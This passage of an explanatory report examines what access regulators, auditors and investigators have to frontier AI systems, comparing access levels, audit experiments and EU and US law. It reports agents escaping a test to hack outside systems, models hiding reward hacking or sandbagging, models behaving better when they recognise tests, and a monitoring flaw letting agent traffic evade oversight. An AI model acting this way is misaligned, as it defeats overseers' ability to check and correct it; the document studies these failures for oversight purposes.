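# Information access rights for those who oversee AI systems

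## Who oversees AI systems, and what does a right of access consist of?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking, from outside a company's management, what its AI systems do and how the company builds and runs them. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own systems and publish some of the results. Several kinds of outsiders, called overseers, check those results or run their own tests. The company, called the overseen body, controls access to almost everything they need, including the model, the logs, the internal test results and the people who made the decisions. An access right is an entitlement to such information that the company must honour. Companies voluntarily provide much of the information overseers see today.

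### The overseers

Regulators have to establish whether a company obeys the law. The European Union gives this job to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, for the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Other bodies enforce other parts of the EU's AI Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Government testing institutes have the more technical task of measuring what a model can do, preferably before its public release. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works through agreements with developers. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nine countries and the European Union now develop shared measurement methods through NAAIMES (2026), formerly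 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Third-party auditors are private organisations that check a developer's claims for people who cannot check them, such as customers, insurers and investors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify what a company says about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with outside standards. They want private firms to do most of this work under public supervision, partly to avoid concentrating the power to judge AI in one institution and partly because governments struggle to keep the necessary experts. (Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded an institute that calls for such audits.) The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a more modest role, in which outsiders may confirm a company's safety claims "where appropriate".

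After something goes wrong, incident investigators must reconstruct what the system did, why it did it and who bears responsibility, and their findings must withstand legal challenge. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, a malicious instruction hidden in a prompt, a model update or a weak check on payments. The firm can read its logs, and the company that made the model can examine the model itself. An outside regulator sees only what the assistant said and did, and reaches the least certain conclusion of the three. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators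 also to examine what "motives" drove an AI agent's misbehaviour and how training produced them.

Courts decide whether a company is liable for a particular harm. They can compel evidence, but only for the case in front of them, and usually long after the harm occurred. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that liability rules such as the EU's Product Liability Directive may also oblige a company to disclose evidence to the person suing it. Legislators have the least direct contact with AI systems. They have to judge whether the law works and whether regulators are doing their jobs, relying mostly on what other overseers and the companies tell them.

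*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) outlines a scheme in which access roughly follows responsibility: full access for a company's internal teams, partial or full access for regulators, partial access for trusted auditors, and only the ability to type questions, which anyone has, for academics and users. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could only query the model and that deeper access remained rare. The scheme is therefore better read as a description of the access each group could plausibly have.

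None of these overseers knows what the overseen body has left out, although the body itself does. An auditor who has read 500 documents cannot tell from them whether there were 501 or 5,000 in total. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. They grade audits by four assurance levels. At the lowest, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, the auditor gathers evidence directly but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. Only the top level is meant to rule out deliberate deception, and they consider that level infeasible today.

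### Four levels of access, and one suspicious chatbot

Suppose an AI company offers a shopping assistant, and customers complain that it tells them no cheaper version of a product exists when one does. The company can give an auditor four kinds of access, and the kind it gives determines what the auditor can find out. Casper and colleagues defined these four kinds, adapting the first three from software testing and adding the last.

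Black-box access is limited to sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. The auditor could ask the assistant several thousand questions with known answers, count the false replies, and check whether they favour the more expensive product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it produces concrete evidence about the system. But a count of false replies does not show whether a reply was a lie or a mistake, and it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. A developer who learns the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is harder to defend now, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better for it, a problem known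 as evaluation awareness.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing a reply. The auditor can then check whether the assistant gave the highest probability to "yes, there is a cheaper one" when asked a neutrally worded question, but still told the customer no. The auditor might also train a lie detector. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) did this with four large language models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, training a small second network to tell lies from honest replies.

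With white-box access, the auditor can inspect all of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), activations and gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The auditor can usually also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further. An algorithm can use the gradients to search for the customer questions that trigger the lie, so the auditor doesn't have to guess them. Fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that doesn't appear in ordinary use. A more limited arrangement, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, lets the auditor run any such procedure but not copy the weights. Pressure for this kind of access is growing. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside testers may soon find it hard to verify safety claims about loss of control.

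Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, logs, internal test results, documents and staff. An auditor might find that the company's standing instructions tell the assistant to promote the premium product and not to mention the other one. The model was then following instructions, and weeks spent studying its activations would not have revealed this. A test report from the previous spring might also show that engineers knew about the behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists many such sources, from compute records and board minutes to "casual conversations" with employees. But an auditor who has every document and no way to query the assistant cannot run even the simplest test on it. An overseer can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse, so it is not a fourth level above white-box.

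Sources define these labels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lets a black-box evaluator read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies this as grey-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, with no view into the model. Readers therefore learn little from an audit report that specifies only "grey-box access", and a law that used the phrase without listing what it covers would invite disputes over its meaning.

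### Rights, permissions and the difference they make

Access by permission can be deep, and a right can be shallow. What separates them is what happens when the company says no.

The European AI Office can now enforce its requests for access. From August 2025, the makers of the most advanced models had legal duties, including a duty to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing one. The Office held technical talks with them about compliance but had no enforcement powers yet, according to the European Commission's guidance on the Act. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, obtain a model for evaluation, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Next Web notes that refusing an information request is sufficient grounds for a fine.

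CAISI's access has no such backing. Under its agreements, developers "may provide" models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Private auditors are in the same or a weaker position, working under confidential contracts that each company negotiates separately. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026).

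Needing a company's permission for access can also affect an overseer's judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let a small outside team investigate. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from allowing future investigations, and they wrote in a footnote to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. An overseer with a right to return would have had less reason to consider how the report might affect future access.

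A company that says it has "shared information" with an overseer may have given either a briefing or primary evidence. A briefing is the company's own account of the evidence, while primary evidence is the original records, transcripts, systems or witnesses. In the shopping assistant example, a slide stating that internal tests found no deception is a briefing. The test questions, the scoring rules and the assistant's replies are primary evidence, and only someone who has them can discover that the tests never asked about cheaper products. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objects to leaving safety to whichever people a chief executive wishes to brief, but it is equally skeptical of a federal review shaped by intelligence officials and technology companies.

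Access rights also differ in whether overseers may report what they see. Companies often reserve the right to redact a report before publication. The extreme case is the restricted briefing, where a few named people may not share what they learn with colleagues, staff or the public.

### Six questions about any access right

A grant of access, whether required by law or voluntary, determines six things: what the overseer may see, who chooses that material, when the overseer may see it, which people may have access, who may refuse and on what grounds, and what the overseer may publish. METR's terms of work at OpenAI cover all six.

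| Question | METR's investigation at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|
| What may the overseer see? | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board. The team could not query the main model involved. |
| Who chooses it? | OpenAI. It picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ran a broader search after the team pointed out gaps. |
| When? | Six days on the premises, over three visits, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. |
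| By whom? | Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research. |
| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | OpenAI. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. |
| What may be published? | The general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. |

Debate tends to focus on what an overseer may see. Charnock and colleagues classify access by model, information and time allowed, which covers that question and part of the question of timing. Who chooses the material gets less attention but can matter as much, because an overseer who must name the documents it wants can ask only for those it knows about. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing random samples from the logs, so that neither side chooses. Timing involves two separate limits, the date on which the overseer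 gets access and the period it may ask about. An evaluator who gets access before release can still influence the decision to release.

The same paper applies a rule from financial auditing to refusals. If a company withholds something without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference and say so in the findings. Disputes would go to an independent mediator. These measures would give a voluntary arrangement some of the force of a right, provided the company cared about the verdict.

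Even advocates of openness make exceptions when it comes to publication. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as they can by default. According to UK AISI's summary, it also recommends withholding test material on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, as well as methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

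Parliamentary intelligence committees are a useful comparison because they oversee agencies that hold nearly all the evidence about their own conduct. Some of the agencies' secrecy is justified, since publishing an informant's name could get the informant killed. AI developers also have some justified secrets, along with others that merely protect a product or spare embarrassment, and an outsider who has not seen a document cannot easily tell which kind it contains. Committees such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee have been arguing over versions of the same six questions for decades, and have left a record of what they asked for and what they got. The comparison is limited because an intelligence agency spends public money and answers to ministers, whereas an AI developer is usually a private company with shareholders and competitors, so a legislature may not have the same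 power over it.

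## What must an overseer see to judge an AI system?

Companies and auditors have argued for years over how much of an AI system an outsider needs to see. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues published the standard reply in 2024, quoting Google's claim and calling it unsubstantiated. Later experiments support part of their reply.

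### The case against testing from outside

Their argument starts from the limits of testing a model with a finite number of prompts. An auditor who finds one prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has shown that the fault exists. If ten thousand prompts fail to do so, the auditor has learned only about those prompts, and the faults that testing misses tend to be unusual ones, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger). A tester who sees only the reply also can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. Asking the model to explain its answer helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match the process that produced the answer.

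White-box access lets auditors use other methods. Gradient-based searches find attacks that no human tester would think to type, including strings that look like gibberish. Researchers have built such attacks on open models and used them successfully against closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Auditors can also fine-tune a model to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. A small number of harmful examples is sometimes enough to restore the ability.

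Casper and colleagues' clearest example is sycophancy, the habit of pandering to a user's views. An auditor may want to know whether a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. To show that it does not, an auditor who can only compare answers can do no more than collect cases in which they stayed the same. An auditor with access to the activations can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to act on. If it succeeds, the result is less conclusive, since a model might represent a user's politics and never use them.

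Outside-the-box access lets auditors find problems that arise earlier in a system's development. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. An auditor who knows which tests a company has already run can also spend time on different ones.

The 2024 paper surveyed techniques but did not measure how much more auditors find by using them. It acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that the tools for interpreting activations are imperfect. Three of its authors worked at the evaluator Apollo Research. Its main conclusion is nonetheless now widely accepted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. Experiments on whether more scrutiny finds more faults have had mixed results.

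### What more access bought in three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit in November 2026. They simulated each auditor with a small network, called a probe, and varied its access, data and compute together. Access ranged from the model's answer alone, to the numerical scores behind that answer, to the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output and moving back towards the input. Data was the number of queries, and compute was the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times.

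One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for it and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Among the larger probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1, while extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who can already see outputs mostly needs more of them.

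Access mattered far more for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, which is one way to make a biased model look fair. For this task, the researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probes stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters they had. The numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer, nearest the input, another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data improved detection little.

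The lie-detection task used full-sized language models (versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters). Each had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each earlier layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

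These results show how far more transcripts can substitute for access to a model's activations. A probe given 100 transcripts and activations from one hidden layer scored 0.92, while a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden-layer activations scored 0.90. Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer, and the best result, 0.98, required both the layer and the additional transcripts. On Mistral, though, more data could make up for the missing layer. If a company refuses to share activations, a regulator might therefore ask for more transcripts instead, but would need to know how many are enough for that particular model. From the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma.

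The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training, which is a problem for auditors, who cannot choose what kind of lie a model will tell. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On Llama and Mistral, the probes did no better than chance at detecting lies in which the model, under pressure from a harmful request, chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. More data usually made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie, and for some lies so did more access, plausibly because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies they trained on.

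The study also leaves out much of what auditors ask for. Its deepest level of access reveals the hidden layers but not the weights, gradients or training data, and its simulated auditors could not fine-tune the models. The finding of diminishing returns therefore applies only to hidden layers, and a company that cited it against fine-tuning access would be going beyond what the study tested. The first two tasks used toy models with five inputs, and every probe learned from labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault will not have.

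### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested that harder situation in a game. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in its own scoring, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface failed.

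The result supports the 2024 argument, but one model and four teams are a small sample. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of having the weights from the benefit of having the training data. The successful team may have needed the weights, or it may have got most of its help from the training data, which a company could share without exposing the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, built a larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and taught the models not to confess. An AI agent then audited the models, using a different tool each time, and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that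 to 58.0 percent. It had a second model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format.

Another black-box tool made the model write the user's lines instead of its own. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When it had to write as a user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this. None of the tools that used activations helped with that behaviour.

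Those tools did raise the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but they lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession. One tool pushed the models' activations towards honesty. The models then often reported faults they did not have, the agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

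This counts against the view that deeper access always helps, but the auditor was responsible for part of the failure. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and often failed to use a helpful tool or misread its output. It also had no training data and could not fine-tune the models. The best-performing tools needed more than an ordinary chat window offers, so an agreement that promises "black-box access" should specify whether that includes raw text completion.

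Fine-tuning has a better record. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, describe a contest between a team that hid sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) in some models and a team that tried to detect it. Questioning the models from outside failed, and reading their activations gave mixed results. Training them on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so the detecting team still misjudged most of the models. On this evidence, an overseer who can get only one kind of access should ask for fine-tuning rather than activations, at least when judging what a model can do.

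### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has added a new argument for deeper access. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a joint piece by Apollo Research and Brundage's institute AVERI, argues that an evaluator who reads a model's chain of thought will learn that the model has recognised a test only if it writes its suspicion down. The evaluator therefore needs access to the model's activations to detect an unwritten suspicion, and a way to remove the suspicion to learn whether it changes the model's behaviour.

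Two sets of figures support this. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Deleting the model's remarks about being in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. In its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found written signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8 percent and unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5 percent.

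The figures support a weaker claim than the one in the title. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which is far less access than weights and gradients. It also suggests that ordinary tests understate the problem by nearly half but still detect it, since the unedited model misbehaved covertly 13.2 percent of the time. The Mythos Preview numbers depend on Anthropic's interpretation of activations, and an outside evaluator would need both the access to repeat that interpretation and a way to check it. The piece does not compare evaluators with and without white-box access. Apollo Research also advises evaluators to assume that awareness always distorts black-box results, which may be prudent but goes beyond the data. The firm would benefit from the access it recommends.

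Its specific requests are for the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and activations. It also says that outsiders should be able to suppress evaluation awareness where a company does so in its own tests. The most useful proposal may be the rule behind that last request, that outside evaluators get the equivalent of whatever the company's own testers used unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule would not go out of date as methods change.

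### Three levels, and whether one kind of access can replace another

Charnock and colleagues had already arranged such requests on a scale in January 2026, in which each level includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions saved during training, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | Standing instructions, topics included in and excluded from training data, the company's statements about its own tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
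| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, responses of the safety filters | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, unrestricted choice of fine-tuning objective, direct access to the safety filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

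They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. Apollo Research's list falls between AL2 and AL3, since it includes fine-tuning from AL2 and activations from AL3.

The levels are also an attempt to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but leaves undefined. Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with what the Code calls best practice, AL2 with the state of the art, and AL3 with "more innovative" methods. This is their reading of the Code, and they admit that others could read it differently. They also relied on public information about what companies provide, so companies may provide more access under private arrangements.

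They write that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, a backdoor would remain very hard to find by querying the model even if the evaluator had the full training dataset. They do allow that deeper access or better information could partly make up for a short evaluation. Their view conflicts less with the November experiments than it seems to, because Goyal and colleagues traded amounts of evidence about a fault they could already describe. Someone hunting for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger and could send millions of queries without hitting it. An access rule could reasonably let companies offer more data in place of deeper access for a defined measurement, such as a fairness gap, but not for an open-ended search.

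### What only documents and staff can show

Some of the most important questions are about the company itself. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Changing a single setting could let an agent's traffic pass under a false label and escape monitoring. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. They want evaluators to work inside companies with roughly an employee's access, and to combine evidence from live systems, documents and conversations with staff, because each can expose gaps in the others.

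Staff know about practices that nobody wrote down, and an interviewer can compare what they say with the official account. However, employees may censor themselves when evaluators are around, or move delicate discussions elsewhere.

An overseer can use training records and saved versions of a model to trace its history. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that during one stage of o3's training, the share of cases in which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. A bad tendency can also grow during training, yet the finished model might show no trace of it if the model has learned to describe it in innocent terms or stopped writing it down.

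Records determine what an auditor can honestly conclude. Brundage and colleagues give sample findings for different grades of audit. After three weeks with an interface, an auditor might report no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding would not be reassuring if the company routinely ignored its own release procedure. An auditor with internal records could confirm that the company followed the procedure, though this would be little evidence of whether the system can assist with cyberattacks.

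Some evidence disappears quickly after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that systems rarely save activations or the exact text a model was working from, and that a developer may update the model without announcing it. An investigator who queries the model a month later may therefore be testing a different version.

The table below gives the least access that could plausibly be enough to answer some common audit questions, assuming the overseer has the time and skill to use it.

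| Audit question | Least access needed | What the overseer would otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box, with enough queries | Little; extra access barely helped in the tests by Goyal and colleagues |
| Can the model give dangerous help? | Black-box, including a version without safety training | Abilities hidden behind refusals and filters |
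| Is the model underperforming on purpose, or could someone restore a suppressed ability? | Fine-tuning | Abilities that careful prompting does not bring out |
| Did the company swap the model's answer for another? | Grey-box: numerical scores and activations | Any sign of the swap, if the overseer sees only a yes or no |
| Is a given reply a lie? | Grey-box: activations from the last layer, with labelled examples of similar lies | Lies that look like honest replies in the text |
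| Does the model behave better because it recognises a test? | Chain of thought with permission to edit it; activations for unwritten awareness | Suspicions the model does not write down, and their effect |
| Does a hidden trigger set off bad behaviour? | White-box, ideally with training data | Triggers nobody thought to try |
| When did a bad tendency appear, and what caused it? | Versions saved during training, plus training data and records | Tendencies that the finished model no longer shows |
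| Did the training data contain illegal or biased material? | Outside-the-box: the data itself | Material that the model never repeats |
| Does monitoring cover the company's own AI agents? | Outside-the-box: the live monitoring system, logs and engineers | Agents whose activity nobody checks |
| Did the company follow its own release rules? | Outside-the-box: decision records, internal test results and interviews | Exceptions, overruled objections and discarded results |
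| What worries do staff have that they never put in writing? | Outside-the-box: private interviews | Nearly all of it |

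## What access do laws and company agreements give AI overseers now?

As of December 2026, the European Commission has a legal right to most of the access described above, including a model's weights. No American authority has an equivalent right, and the British and American testing institutes see only what developers agree to show them. But the European right is only four months old, and the Commission has used it mainly to ask questions.

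### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, request information from any company that makes a general-purpose model. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act already requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The Scientific Panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts, can ask the Commission to send such a request if a third of its members agree. The AI Office may refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

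The AI Office can also test a model itself, after consulting a board of member states. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of this power, allows testing either to check compliance when the answers to an information request were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of the whole EU. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an alert from the Scientific Panel as the trigger for a systemic-risk evaluation. But Article 92 allows these evaluations "in particular following" an alert, so the Office doesn't have to wait for one.

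Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, gives more detail, listing internal access, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The European Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, or more. It may also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep the test questions secret.

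The list doesn't name fine-tuning, but it is open-ended, and evaluators with the weights and enough computing power could fine-tune the model themselves. A company is more likely to dispute whether the access requested is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It could argue that a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge requires a version of the model without safeguards, but no deeper access. The Commission makes the first decision on that point.

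The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they had with an AI company in at least the previous 12 months. That could be awkward, because many evaluators with relevant experience have worked for the developers. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify them, and the company under evaluation may object to an expert.

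Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities and their outside experts to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it. If the Commission moves towards fining a company, the company can see the Commission's file. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts may read other parties' documents without redactions, but may not show them to the company.

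### Offices, staff and source code

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 lets the AI Office enter a company's offices and question its staff, powers that neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions. They cover AI systems, meaning products as opposed to the models inside them, when the same company makes both the system and the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or when the system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Under the law, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), inspectors may examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms. The Office can also order a company to keep documents, and can impose daily penalties until it submits to an inspection.

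These inspection powers would help overseers get information that is available only from documents and staff, but they have two large gaps. Inspectors may enter only premises inside the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Inspections must also concern the Act's requirements for AI systems, and the most demanding of those do not apply yet.

Those duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. National authorities will then have full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, they can get source code only if they show that they need it to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and that tests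 and checks based on the documents and data have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. This partly matches the position on source code that Google lobbied for in 2021.

The amending law left Article 74 and its right to source code unchanged. But that right will have little use before December 2027, because the requirements that authorities would use the code to check don't apply until then. Even after that, many products will fall outside it. A hiring tool already on the market by then is exempt from the rules unless its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

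In 2026 the Commission can ask for the weights of the world's most advanced models, but a national authority that suspects a recruitment program of bias does not yet have the right to read its code. Even when it gains that right, it will have to try everything else first.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose AI models on 24 August 2026. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not say which companies had received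 them, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The heading raises the legal question of whether a company must answer a request for information. Under the new rules on AI systems, a company may decline a simple request, though any answer it gives must be accurate, and only a formal decision compels a reply. Article 91, which covers models, has no such option, and Lawfare reads it as allowing fines for any company that fails to respond. A company could still use the heading to test the Commission's resolve.

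In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two recipients of the AI Office's requests. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

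Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission can demand the weights of a model on the market but can't require the company to explain how an unreleased one escaped. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's servers is being tested in such conditions, although the drafters were writing about planned trials. A court may have to settle the matter. Until it does, the EU's access is least certain before a model's release, which is also when outsiders know the least about it.

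All the uses reported so far are requests for information. None is an order for access to a model.

### Five months to get Mythos

The longest European dispute over access to a model took place mostly before the Commission had enforcement powers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had far-reaching hacking abilities and gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies. The Commission spent weeks asking for access and did not get it, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its cybersecurity model with the AI Office.

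Anthropic also declined to appear before members of the European Parliament, citing short notice. The decision on EU access to its Mythos model may not have been entirely the company's. A person familiar with the talks said that access would probably need the American government's approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August.

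Anthropic then agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the agreement on 1 June. They still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the original announcement. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

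The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents the testing as one of the first examples of the AI Act at work, and cites Article 55 as the source of the access. But Article 55 sets out companies' duties. Article 92 gives the power to demand a model to the Commission, not to ENISA. Nobody has said that the Commission invoked it, so on the public evidence, ENISA got access because the companies allowed it. The August deadline may have helped, but the Commission hasn't said whether pressure changed Anthropic's mind.

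The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing. Anthropic has released restricted versions with different safeguards, and the configuration matters because safeguards can hide a dangerous ability from a tester.

### What American authorities can see

The most important American law in force is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are briefings in the sense used earlier. The law gives the office no right to see the tests behind a summary or to query the model.

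Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days of discovering it. The law counts four things:

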